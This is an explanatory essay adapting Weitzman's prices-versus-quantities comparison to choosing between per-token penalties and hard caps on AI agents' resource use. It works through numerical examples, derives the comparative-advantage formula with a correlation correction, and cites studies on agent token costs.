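# Prices versus quantities in environmental economics as a model for limiting AI resource use

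## Two ways to limit what an agent uses

"Prices versus quantities" is the problem in environmental economics of how to limit a harmful activity. A government can charge for each unit, as an emissions tax does, or cap the total. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two methods in 1974, with pollution as a leading example, and governments have since tried both on carbon emissions. People who build and run AI agents face a similar choice, because an agent uses computing time and money that somebody else supplies.

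Suppose a software agent has to fix a reported bug in a company's code. It reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often parts of words, and providers bill by the token. The designer, meaning whoever sets the limit (a developer, an operator or a regulator), can limit the agent's token use in two ways. One is a resource penalty, a charge per unit that comes off the agent's score. The designer might subtract $4 for every million tokens and let the agent work out when more effort is no longer worth the charge. The other is a hard cap, a ceiling that something outside the agent enforces. For example, the surrounding software might stop the agent once it has used three million tokens.

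### What an agent consumes, and why anyone would limit it

An AI agent of this kind is a language model running in a loop. In Anthropic's description of its own coding agent, the model reads the request, uses a tool, looks at the result and repeats until the job is finished. A coding agent's tools search files, edit them and run commands. The loop is expensive because, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, every call to the model includes the whole conversation so far. Token use therefore grows with both the number of calls and the amount of old text that each call repeats. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, and found that this work took about a thousand times as many tokens as chatting about code or answering a single question about it.

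Tokens are only one of the resources a designer might limit. Docker, which makes tools for running software, lets users cap a run in money, tokens or working time (*Budget*). *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates internal budgets, which the agent's computation draws on, from external ones, which its actions draw on. The choice of unit matters because reducing one measure can leave another unchanged or raise it. *FlowPlan* points out that providers' discounts for text the model has already processed reduce the bill without reducing the token count. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

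The most obvious reason for a limit is direct cost. From December 1, 2026, Google's price for its Gemini 4 Carbon model is $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost". Such an agent can retry an unreliable test all night, whereas a person at a keyboard notices when a job has gone on too long.

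Heavy use also leaves less capacity for other people. OpenAI says it sets rate limits partly because one customer making too many requests could slow the service for everyone else. In April 2026 GitHub paused new sign-ups to the individual plans of its coding assistant and tightened usage limits, because long agent sessions running in parallel were using far more resources than the plans were designed for.

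A third, more speculative reason is that an agent that uses much more than its task seems to need may also be causing side effects nobody wanted. A designer who cannot list those effects in advance can at least limit the resource. The evidence for this is thin, and resource use is at best an imperfect sign of harm. In the expensive runs that Bai and colleagues examined, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, which is wasteful but does not harm anyone else.

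### Taxes, limits and permits

Economists call the underlying problem an externality. *Prices versus quantities*, Hsu's encyclopedia chapter on environmental law, defines it as an effect of a decision on someone else that the decision-maker does not take into account. Factory smoke is the usual example. For an agent whose score depends only on fixing the bug, even the bill is an externality, because the operator pays it and it doesn't affect the score. The delay to other users is another.

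The trade-off is between marginal value, which is what one more unit of the resource adds to the agent's task, and marginal harm, which is the expected damage to others from that unit. Marginal value normally falls as use rises, because the agent does the most useful work first. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. This is consistent with falling marginal value, but a run may be long because it went badly, so the comparison does not show what another million tokens would have added to a given run.

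The British economist A. C. Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) to tax a harmful activity at a rate equal to the harm done by one more unit of it. A factory owner would still choose how much smoke to emit, but would compare the tax on each further tonne with the cost of preventing it, and so take the damage to the neighbours into account.

An emissions limit instead fixes the amount a factory may emit. The factory pays nothing for emissions up to that amount and may not exceed it. According to Hsu, American environmental statutes of the 1970s tended to regulate this way, by individual source or class of source. But cleaning up costs some factories much more than others, and a regulator who sets each limit separately will rarely know which ones.

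Cap-and-trade fixes the total but not each polluter's share. The idea comes from John Dales's *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). The government issues permits that add up to the total it will accept, and polluters buy and sell them. A factory that can cut emissions cheaply sells permits to one that cannot, and this trading, rather than the government, sets the price of emissions. The coding agent works alone and has nobody to trade with, so its cap is a fixed limit on what it can use.

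### Why the two limits match when the designer knows everything

Weitzman's comparison seems not to have been applied to an agent's penalty and cap in the literature, so what follows is an analogy with illustrative figures. Suppose the coding agent's first tokens are worth $10 per million, and this marginal value falls by $2 with each million used. After *q* million tokens, marginal value is 10 − 2*q*. Marginal harm starts at $1 per million, roughly the bill if most of the tokens are cheap re-read text. It rises by $1 with each million as the agent slows other users down, so it is 1 + *q*. The agent's score is the dollar value of its work minus any penalty.

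| Tokens used (millions) | Marginal value ($ per million) | Marginal harm ($ per million) | Total value minus total harm ($) | Agent's score under a $4 penalty ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 7.50 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13.50 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 7.50 | 5 |

With no limit, the agent works until more tokens would add nothing to the task, which happens at five million, and the net benefit to everyone is $7.50. The best level is three million, where marginal value and marginal harm are both $4 per million and the net benefit is $13.50. A designer who knows both curves can reach that level with either a penalty or a cap, and use, value and harm will be the same. Under a penalty of $4 per million, the agent stops at three million because further tokens are worth less than the penalty. Under a cap of three million, the software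 stops the agent there, even though more tokens would still add value to the task.

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* gives the general version. A planner wants the quantity that maximises benefit minus cost, which is where marginal benefit equals marginal cost. The planner can order that quantity, or set a price equal to marginal benefit and marginal cost at that point and let the producer maximise profit. With complete knowledge, there is "a formal identity" between the two methods. Weitzman also rejects the common argument that prices require less information, because the planner has to know where the curves cross to set either the right price or the right quantity. In the example, working out the $4 price takes the same information as working out the quantity of three million.

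The identity holds only if the curves have the usual shape, with marginal value falling, a condition Weitzman puts in a footnote. Agents' tasks can violate it. Suppose the first million tokens add $2 of value, the second $4 and the third, which completes the fix, $9. The third million would also overload a shared server and do $20 of damage, so the designer wants the agent to stop at two. A cap can achieve this, but no fixed penalty per token can, because the agent uses all three million if the penalty is below $5 per million and none if it is above $5. Real tasks can also produce most of their value at the end. In Avilla's demonstration, an agent researching a market brief had made eleven tool calls and written nothing when it hit a cap of ten cents. After Avilla raised the cap, it finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83.

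When the curves are well-behaved, the penalty and the cap give different results only under uncertainty. Suppose the bug turns out to be harder than the designer expected, which raises the marginal value of tokens by $2 per million, to 12 − 2*q*. The agent under the $4 penalty now uses four million tokens, while the capped agent still uses three. The best level has risen to about 3.67 million, so the penalty allows too much use and the cap too little. Weitzman asked which of them comes closer, and the answer depends on how steep the two curves are relative to each other.

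Agent designers will usually face this uncertainty. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and that in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. When the models were asked beforehand to predict their own usage, their estimates correlated with the true figures at 0.39 at best and were systematically too low. These findings concern how much agents use rather than what that use is worth, but a designer who cannot forecast usage is unlikely to know its value precisely.

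### From pollution to agents

| Pollution | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Polluter | Agent |
| Regulator | Designer |
| Tonne of emissions | Million tokens, or another unit of a resource |
| Cost of cutting one more tonne (marginal abatement cost) | Task value lost by using one unit less (marginal value) |
| Damage from one more tonne | Marginal harm |
| Emissions tax | Resource penalty |
| Emissions limit or allowance | Hard cap or enforced budget |
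| Tradable permits | Tradable cap, a fixed total whose shares can move between agents |

The row on abatement cost is the least obvious. A factory that emits a tonne less has to buy a filter or make less of its product. An agent that uses a million fewer tokens instead gives up some chance of finishing the job, or of finishing it well. Hsu's chapter takes a similar approach to pollution, treating the cost of abating as the benefit a polluter loses by emitting less. Weitzman's model counts clean air as the product, so the tokens an agent leaves unused correspond to output in that model.

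A "budget" is not always a hard cap. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running countdown of the tokens it has left, and calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap", so the model may exceed it. A separate setting cuts off the output of each request, and only that setting belongs in the table. Even enforced caps can be exceeded slightly. The session that Avilla capped at ten cents reached twelve because the platform lets the request that crosses the limit finish before it pauses the agent.

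A polluter pays a tax in money, but a penalty on an agent only lowers the score used to train it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tried both kinds of limit in training a coding agent. In one version they subtracted a penalty from the reward, starting with the agent's first action, and in another they ended each attempt when the budget ran out. The company Cursor also trained a commercial coding model with a penalty. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that combines tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty per unit shrinks as the run gets longer, whereas the rate of Pigou's tax is constant.

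A factory that ignores an emissions tax still owes it, and the government can spend the revenue on the people who breathe the smoke. An agent's penalty raises no money, so if the agent ignores it, the operator still pays the full bill and other users wait just as long. The penalty can work only by changing what the agent does, whereas a hard cap stops the agent whether or not training has taught it to economise.

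## The formula that compares a penalty with a cap

When a bug proves harder than the designer expected, an agent under a fixed penalty uses too many tokens and an agent under a fixed cap uses too few. Weitzman's 1974 paper gives a formula for determining which error is worse on average. The formula depends on how steeply marginal value falls with use, how steeply marginal harm rises, and how wrong the designer's estimate of marginal value is likely to be.

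### Weitzman's model

In Weitzman's model, a planner wants some amount *q* of a good. Producing it costs *C*(*q*, θ) and brings benefits *B*(*q*, η), where θ and η stand for what the planner does not know about costs and benefits. Weitzman treats θ mainly as a gap in the planner's information. Even the engineers closest to production cannot say in advance what every level of output would cost. A firm given a price or an amount to produce can find the cheapest method by trial and error, but the planner must choose the price or amount before that happens.

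An ideal instruction would specify a different quantity or price for every possible θ and η. This would remove the uncertainty and make prices and quantities equivalent again. Weitzman rules it out as too complicated to write and to follow, and adds that often only the producer learns the true θ. The planner therefore sets a single number and keeps it until the next revision. That number, whether a price or a quantity, will almost always turn out to have been wrong.

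Weitzman defines the comparative advantage of prices, Δ (delta), as the expected net benefit under the best price minus the expected net benefit under the best quantity. A positive Δ favours the price. The result is

Δ = σ²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + σ²/(2*C*″)

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, meaning the average squared error. *C*″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because each additional unit costs more than the last. *B*″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative.

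For an agent, whose unused tokens are the good, *C*″ becomes *b*, the rate at which marginal value falls as use rises, and *B*″ becomes −*h*, where *h* is the rate at which marginal harm rises. The planner's error about marginal cost becomes the value shock, the gap between the marginal value the designer expected and the one the agent meets. Substituting these gives

Δ = σ²(*b* − *h*)/(2*b*²)

*Prices versus Quantities Reconsidered* (Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman, 2004) gives an equivalent formula directly in terms of use and damage, for firms whose inputs, such as fertiliser, raise output but also pollute.

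### Deriving the agent form

The running example uses new figures from here on. The designer expects marginal value to be 10 − *x* dollars per million tokens, where *x* is use in millions of tokens. The bug may be harder or easier than it looks, which adds a shock θ of +$2 or −$2 to marginal value, with equal probability. The agent learns which as it works, but the designer knows only the odds. Marginal harm is $3.60 per million at 6.4 million tokens and rises with use at the rate *h*.

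Start with the cap. Because the shock averages zero, expected marginal value is 10 − *x*, and the best cap is the level at which this equals marginal harm. At 6.4 million tokens both are $3.60, so the designer sets the cap there. Call this level *x*₀ and the common value *p*₀. Measured from that point, the two lines are

marginal value = *p*₀ + θ − *b*(*x* − *x*₀)

marginal harm = *p*₀ + *h*(*x* − *x*₀)

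In the example *b* is 1, because marginal value falls by $1 with each million tokens.

Setting marginal value equal to a penalty *p* gives the agent's use:

*x* = *x*₀ + (*p*₀ − *p* + θ)/*b*

With a penalty of $3.60, the agent uses 8.4 million tokens on a hard bug and 4.4 million on an easy one.

To choose the best penalty, the designer has to know how much better or worse it is to use *x* than to use *x*₀. This is the area between the marginal value line and the marginal harm line from *x*₀ to *x*:

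θ(*x* − *x*₀) − ½(*b* + *h*)(*x* − *x*₀)²

Putting the agent's response into this expression and averaging over the shock gives

σ²/*b* − (*b* + *h*)[σ² + (*p*₀ − *p*)²]/(2*b*²)

The penalty appears only in the squared term, which lowers the total unless *p* equals *p*₀. The best penalty is therefore *p*₀, or $3.60, the same figure at which the designer set the cap.

The cap holds use at *x*₀ whatever the shock, so it scores zero on this measure. The best penalty's score is then the whole difference between the two instruments:

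Δ = σ²/*b* − (*b* + *h*)σ²/(2*b*²) = σ²(*b* − *h*)/(2*b*²)

The term σ²/*b* is the gain from letting the agent use more tokens when they are worth more. The amount subtracted is the loss from swings in use, which grows with both slopes. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, obtained the same formula for comparing a pollution tax with a pollution standard when costs and damages are straight lines.

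### The example with flat and steep harm

Suppose marginal harm rises slowly, by 25 cents with each million tokens. The variance of the shock is 4, so Δ is 4 × (1 − 0.25)/2, and the penalty is better by $1.50 per task. If marginal harm instead rises by $4 with each million tokens, Δ is 4 × (1 − 4)/2, and the cap is better by $6 per task. The table shows the calculation. Use is in millions of tokens, and each loss is how far net benefit falls below what a designer who knew the shock in advance would achieve.

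| Slope of marginal harm (*h*) | Value shock ($) | Best use | Use under the cap | Use under the penalty | Loss under the cap ($) | Loss under the penalty ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +2 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 1.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 1.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | +2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 0.40 | 6.40 |
| 4 | −2 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.40 | 6.40 |

The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the best level of use differs. When marginal harm is nearly flat, a hard bug justifies many extra tokens, and the penalty lets the agent use them. When marginal harm rises steeply, the best level hardly changes with the difficulty of the bug, so a fixed cap stays close to it.

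In general, the best level shifts by θ/(*b* + *h*), and the cap's error equals that full shift because the cap stays fixed. Under the penalty, the agent moves by θ/*b*, which overshoots the best level by *h*/*b* times the cap's error. This ratio is 0.25 in the flat case and 4 in the steep one. The penalty's error is smaller than the cap's whenever *h* is less than *b*, so the sign of Δ depends only on which slope is larger.

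A binding cap implies a shadow price, which is the gain from relaxing the cap by one unit. At a cap of 6.4 million tokens, the shadow price is about $5.60 per million tokens on a hard bug and $1.60 on an easy one, and the average is the $3.60 penalty. As Weitzman (2018) describes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, a fixed price stabilises marginal cost and lets the quantity vary, and a fixed quantity does the reverse.

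### What the slopes and the variance do

The variance affects how much better one instrument is than the other, but not which one is better. Halving the shock to $1 either way cuts the advantage to a quarter in both cases, leaving the penalty ahead by about 38 cents in the flat case and the cap ahead by $1.50 in the steep one. A designer who can predict marginal value closely therefore loses little by choosing the wrong instrument.

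The choice between a penalty and a cap also matters little when the marginal value line is very steep, because the agent will stop at nearly the same point under either one. It matters a great deal when the line is nearly flat, because the value of further tokens then barely falls as the agent works, and a small error in the penalty or a small surprise in the task produces a large change in use.

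This makes the formula lopsided, because the penalty's advantage has a maximum for any given *h*, while the cap's advantage grows without limit as *b* approaches zero. The penalty's maximum is σ²/(8*h*), reached when *b* is twice *h*. With a shock of only 50 cents either way, *h* at 0.25 and the same starting point of 6.4 million tokens, the penalty's advantage can never exceed 12.5 cents. But if *b* is 0.1, the agent under the penalty uses either 1.4 or 11.4 million tokens, and the cap's advantage is $1.88. Weitzman concluded that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities, because quantities are "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes".

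Weitzman's example of an extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and military units to supply aircraft is inefficient, because a flight costs some of them much more than others. Offering a price per flight would get the flights at the lowest cost, but nobody would know in advance how many would be supplied. Too few would be a disaster and any extra would be useless, so Weitzman prefers the order. A designer has a similar reason to prefer a cap when slightly too much use would crash a server that other people need.

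Weitzman also observed that companies almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting divisions maximise profit, although nothing prevents them. Ford and General Motors had tried such schemes on a limited scale and gone back to ordinary planning. He wrote that the price system "does not itself pass the market test" as a way to allocate resources inside a firm. This is relevant here because an agent running on its operator's computers looks more like a division of a company than like an independent polluter. But it is weak evidence against using prices for agents. Weitzman conceded that the parts of a firm may affect one another in ways that prices handle badly, and that this may be why the firm exists at all. An agent working alone on a bug may not affect other work in this way.

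### Why uncertainty about harm drops out

The formula includes the variance of the value shock but not the designer's uncertainty about the level of harm. If that uncertainty is independent of the value shock, it doesn't affect which instrument is better or by how much.

In the example, if marginal harm turns out to be $1 per million tokens higher than the designer thought at every level of use, the capped agent still uses 6.4 million tokens and does $6.40 of extra harm. The agent under the penalty still uses 8.4 or 4.4 million and does $8.40 or $4.40 of extra harm, which also averages $6.40. As Adar and Griffin explain for pollution, the amount a firm emits under a tax depends only on its own costs of control. A surprise about damage changes how harmful the emissions are, but the firm does not react to it, so it gives no reason to prefer one instrument over the other. A surprise about control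 costs can give a reason, because it changes what the firm emits under a tax but not under a standard.

This surprises people because harm is usually what they know least about. Adar and Griffin thought that control agencies had only "vague ideas" of the damage pollution does. Estimates of its health costs had large errors, and the damage from a given discharge changed with the wind. But harm that might be very large can justify a stricter limit without justifying a cap. The amount of harm to expect determines how strict the limit should be, while harm affects the choice between a penalty and a cap only through its expected slope, *h*. If the designer in the flat case learns that marginal harm is $1 higher than it seemed, the best cap falls from 6.4 to 5.6 million tokens and the best penalty rises from $3.60 to $4.40, but the penalty's advantage is still $1.50. A possible disaster at high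 levels of use is a reason for a cap when it makes that slope steep.

The result also assumes that uncertainty about costs is independent of uncertainty about benefits. Weitzman defended this assumption as a base case in 2018, because the unknowns behind costs are likely to differ from those behind benefits. This is often plausible for the coding agent, since how hard a bug is has little to do with how busy a shared server is. According to Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, environmental economists had for two decades generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice between a penalty and a cap, although it does matter when it is correlated with uncertainty about costs.

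### What makes the slopes steep or flat for an agent

Experiments on reasoning give some idea of *b*. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 60 problems from an American mathematics competition, making them reason for set numbers of tokens. One model answered 28.2% correctly with 500 tokens, 37.8% with 2,000, 46.5% with 4,000, 53.8% with 8,000 and 55.8% with 12,000. With 16,000 it fell back to 54.9%, and the researchers found many cases in which longer reasoning led a model to abandon a correct answer. On these figures, another thousand tokens added about 6.4 percentage points between 500 and 2,000 tokens and 1.8 between 4,000 and 8,000, but reduced accuracy after 12,000. Marginal value therefore falls along a curve rather than a straight line, dropping by more than a point per thousand tokens early on and by about a fifth of a point later.

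*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared model families that let users choose a level of reasoning effort, and found that returns diminished sharply beyond a moderate level in every family.

The gains from long agent sessions seem to flatten out in the same way. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a piece of software, with up to 100 million tokens per session. They rated the best solution at each budget on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players by their game results. Every agent kept improving, but at large budgets a tenfold increase in tokens added fewer points than starting again several times and keeping the best attempt, a method whose rating grows with the logarithm of the tokens used.

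If value rises with the logarithm of use, marginal value is proportional to 1/*x* and its slope to 1/*x*². After ten times as many tokens, marginal value is a tenth as large and its slope a hundredth. Value in dollars may not track Elo points, since the designer may value the last improvement to a solution more or less than the first. But if it behaves at all similarly, *b* becomes very small in long sessions, where a penalty gives the least control over use. A cap is then the better choice unless marginal harm is even flatter.

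The value shock is harder to measure. Part of it comes from not knowing how difficult a task is. On mathematics problems grouped by difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that the best amount of reasoning ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest group to 7,500 for the hardest. In coding, human judgment is a poor guide to such differences. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between agents' token use and experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer. Of the problems that experts thought would take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they thought would take over an hour.

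In the model, a designer can estimate from usage records how much the choice between a penalty and a cap matters. An agent's use varies with the shock by θ/*b*, so the variance of use across tasks is σ²/*b*², and Δ is half that variance multiplied by *b* − *h*. This estimate would be misleading if most of the variation were noise. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that token use differed by a factor of 1.34 when an agent repeated a coding task with identical instructions. The task's value does not change between such runs, so a designer should subtract this variation first. It is much smaller than the thirtyfold differences that Bai and colleagues saw in extreme cases, which suggests that token use is usually fairly stable across repeat runs.

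The value of *h* depends mainly on whether capacity is scarce. Weitzman's paper considers a good that an organisation can buy or sell outside in any amount at a fixed price. The marginal benefit of producing more of it is that price, so the line is flat. An operator who can rent more computing power at a constant rate is in the same position. Each extra million tokens costs the same as the last, so *h* is close to zero, and a penalty equal to the rental price leads the agent to the best level of use whatever the shock.

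When capacity is full and the operator cannot add to it quickly, each further request delays other people's work, and the delay gets worse as the queue grows. OpenAI had lifted the five-hour usage limits on its coding agent and a related product, but it restored them for Plus subscribers on August 25, 2026 to manage its computing resources (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). The decision fits the idea that providers turn to quantity limits when capacity is tight, although it does not show how steeply the harm was rising. That steepness also depends on the time available. Weitzman expected benefits to flatten in the long run as an organisation finds substitutes, and an operator who has no spare machines today may have plenty next year.

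A single agent is a small part of the load on a large data centre, so its marginal harm may be nearly flat even when the centre is busy, unless many agents increase their use at the same time. On a small company's only server, the same agent could be most of the load.

Side effects can also make harm rise steeply. Weitzman's example is the point at which pollution makes a river unfit for swimming, where one more unit does far more harm than the units before it. For an agent, the equivalent might be the point at which its files fill a shared disk or its requests use up a colleague's daily allowance on an outside service. The experiments above measured tokens and the quality of the work, not damage to anyone else, so a designer has much less evidence for estimating *h* than *b*.

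### Where the formula stops being reliable

Weitzman derived the formula for shocks small enough that both marginal lines are roughly straight over the range in which use varies. The steep case in the example does not fit this condition well. Its marginal harm line passes through $3.60 at 6.4 million tokens with a slope of 4, so it reaches zero at 5.5 million. At 4.4 million the line is negative, which means the formula counts further tokens as a benefit to other people. If marginal harm instead stays at zero below 5.5 million, the best penalty rises to about $4.33, and the cap still does better, but by about $4 rather than $6.

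Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* that the value of reasoning on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve. A model gets almost nothing right until it has used some minimum number of tokens, then improves rapidly, and then levels off. The falling line in the formula describes only the last part of this curve, so it doesn't fit small token budgets.

The formula also holds only if the shock shifts the whole marginal value line up or down by the same amount. Adar and Griffin looked instead at shocks that multiply costs, which they thought realistic for expensive and unproven technology. With such shocks, the comparison between a tax and a standard depends on the shock's full probability distribution as well as on the slopes. An example would be a bug that doubles the value of every token because it affects a customer who is twice as important.

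In Weitzman's model the producer makes exactly the quantity ordered, whereas an agent can use less than its cap. The difference does not matter in the example, because with no limit the agent would use 8 million tokens on an easy bug and 12 million on a hard one, so the cap of 6.4 million binds in both cases. Brozović and colleagues studied limits that bind on only some firms and found many situations in which the rule about slopes leads to the wrong choice of instrument.

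A larger shock of $5 either way, with *h* at 0.5, produces such a situation here. The formula favours the penalty by $6.25, but only on the assumption that the agent uses its full quota of 6.4 million tokens on an easy bug, when it would stop at 5 million on its own. Knowing this, the designer can ignore easy bugs and set the cap at about 9.7 million, the best level for hard ones. That cap beats the best penalty by about 68 cents, because a generous cap does little harm on tasks that would never reach it.

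Large shocks can also favour the penalty. Goodkind and Coggins (2015), in *The Weitzman price corner*, allowed for an industry responding to a tax by cleaning up completely or not at all. They found that this possibility gives the tax an additional advantage when costs are very uncertain, which can be enough to make it preferable to a quantity limit that would otherwise be recommended. An agent that abandons a task because no token is worth the penalty is making the same kind of all-or-nothing response. When shocks are this large, a designer should calculate the expected net benefits of the penalty and the cap directly instead of comparing slopes.

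The derivation also assumes that the agent recognises the shock and acts on it, but evidence from coding agents casts doubt on this. Bai and colleagues identified 100 problems that all eight of their models failed and 230 that all of them solved. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed, by less than half a million for the two most economical models and about two million for the least economical. The researchers suggest that models cannot reliably tell when a task is beyond them. Such an agent would use many tokens on some tasks where more tokens have no value, so the gain from letting use follow value, the σ²/*b* in the derivation, would be smaller than the formula implies. However, these agents were not working under a penalty, and training with one might teach them to give up sooner.

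Finally, the comparison assumes that the designer sets one fixed number and knows the probabilities. A penalty whose rate rises with use could do better than either a fixed penalty or a fixed cap, and a designer who could revise the limit continuously would have little reason to prefer either of the two. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, argues that Weitzman's approach suits regulators with plenty of information and few instruments, while many real regulators have little information and many instruments. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, objects that nobody can justify assigning precise probabilities to the costs and damages of climate change. This objection applies with some force to a new kind of agent. A designer can estimate σ² after watching a thousand similar bug fixes, but would be guessing when first giving an agent an unfamiliar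 task.

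## When the designer is unsure about value and harm together

A shared server may be busiest just when the work on it matters most. If a company's website goes down, fixing the bug is worth more than usual, and colleagues' agents are probably competing for the same machines. The formula for the penalty's advantage, Δ = σ²(*b* − *h*)/(2*b*²), leaves out this connection because it assumes that surprises about value are independent of surprises about harm. It also assumes that the designer knows how strongly use responds to a penalty, and that value and harm change smoothly as use rises. If any of these assumptions fails, the formula can lead the designer to choose the wrong instrument.

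In the flat case of the running example, marginal value is 12 − *x* dollars per million tokens on a hard bug and 8 − *x* on an easy one, and the two are equally likely. Marginal harm is 2 + 0.25*x*. So *b* is 1, *h* is 0.25 and σ² is 4. The best cap is 6.4 million tokens, the best penalty is $3.60 per million, and the penalty is better by $1.50 per task.

### When valuable work is also harmful work

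Suppose that marginal harm is $1 per million tokens higher than expected on a hard bug and $1 lower on an easy one, at every level of use. The agent's penalty is still $3.60 per million tokens, so it still uses 8.4 million tokens on a hard bug and 4.4 million on an easy one. But the best levels of use move closer together, to 7.2 and 5.6 million, because the extra harm offsets part of the extra value of working longer on a hard bug. Use is now 0.8 million tokens from the best level on every task under the cap and 1.2 million under the penalty, so the cap does better by 50 cents per task.

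The size of this correction depends on the covariance of the two shocks, which is the average of their product. The product is 2 × 1 on a hard bug and −2 × −1 on an easy one, so the covariance is 2. In the original derivation, the gain from letting use follow value was σ²/*b*. When harm has a shock too, part of that gain disappears, because the agent uses more tokens just when they do more harm. The gain becomes (σ² − covariance)/*b*, and the whole formula becomes

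Δ = σ²(*b* − *h*)/(2*b*²) − covariance/*b*

In the example, subtracting 2 turns the penalty's advantage of $1.50 into a disadvantage of 50 cents.

The correction can also favor the penalty. An operator might save difficult bugs for the night, when nobody else needs the server. If marginal harm is then $1 lower on a hard bug and $1 higher on an easy one, the covariance is −2 and the penalty's advantage rises to $3.50. The optimal number of tokens for a hard bug is now 8.8 million, and the penalty lets the agent use nearly that many.

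| Covariance of value and harm | Best use, hard bug (millions) | Best use, easy bug (millions) | Loss under the cap ($) | Loss under the penalty ($) | Penalty's advantage ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 3.60 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 |

Weitzman gave an equivalent correction in a 1974 footnote. A producer who faces a fixed price cuts output when costs are high, which is a mistake if extra output is especially valuable then. According to Bennear (2024), in *Robert N. Stavins (1948–)*, a chapter on Stavins's career, most readers missed the footnote. Stavins's 1996 article showed that correlation between costs and benefits is not unusual and can reverse the choice between prices and quantities.

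Stavins found that, with plausible figures, correlation will turn a recommendation for a price into one for a quantity, and thought the opposite reversal less likely. Bennear says reversals in both directions are possible under reasonable levels of correlation. The agent formula gives some support to Stavins's view. In the flat case, the cap does better than the price once marginal harm rises by more than 37.5 cents for each $1 rise in marginal value. This break-even figure is (*b* − *h*)/(2*b*), so it can never exceed 50 cents, however flat marginal harm is. Reversing a recommendation for a cap can require a much larger change in marginal harm. In the steep case, where *h* is 4, marginal harm would have to fall by more than $1.50 for each $1 rise in marginal value.

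Uncertainty about harm drops out of the basic formula, but it matters when harm is correlated with value. Suppose the correlation is 0.5. If the harm shock is $1 either way, the covariance is 1 and the penalty does better than the cap by 50 cents. If the harm shock is $3 either way, the covariance is 3 and the cap does better by $1.50. A designer who knows very little about harm therefore has to ask whether the unknown part is likely to move with the value of the task.

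Correlation also weakens the case for a penalty when marginal harm is flat, as it is for an operator who rents computing power at a fixed rate. Suppose instead that the rate is $2 higher when the bug is hard and $2 lower when it is easy. The best level is then 6.4 million tokens every time, so a fixed cap is exactly right and a fixed penalty loses $2 per task. Stranlund (2015) similarly concluded in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* that, with correlated uncertainty, constant marginal damage from pollution is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy.

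If the operator can see the rental rate, however, they can adjust the penalty to track it. The agent then pays $5.60 per million on a hard bug and $1.60 on an easy one, and stops at 6.4 million in both cases. Only correlation that the designer cannot observe and adjust for weakens the case for a penalty.

The Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition's *The Future of U.S. Carbon-Pricing Policy* cites research suggesting that technology shocks with lasting effects make the marginal costs and benefits of cutting emissions move together, and that this correlation moderates or even reverses Weitzman's rule for a pollutant that accumulates. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021) modelled two economies that share such a pollutant and found that the linked shifts in costs and damages mattered as much as the ratio of the slopes in ranking a tax against a quota.

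### When the designer cannot predict the response

To predict what a penalty will do, the designer needs to know how quickly marginal value falls. Weitzman also considers a planner who is unsure of the corresponding slope for a producer. Let the agent's response to a shock be its expected response multiplied by a random number that averages 1 and has variance *v*. If this number is independent of the value shock, the formula becomes

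Δ = σ²/(2*b*) − (1 + *v*)*h*σ²/(2*b*²)

Suppose that on half of all tasks marginal value falls so steeply around 6.4 million tokens that the agent stops there whether the shock is positive or negative. On the other half, marginal value falls only half as fast as the designer expected, so the agent's use changes by twice as much, to 10.4 or 2.4 million. The average response is the same as before, but *v* is 1, and the penalty's advantage falls from $1.50 to $1.00 because marginal harm rises with use. Doubling the swing in use quadruples the harm that comes from that rise, which more than cancels the harm avoided on tasks where use doesn't change.

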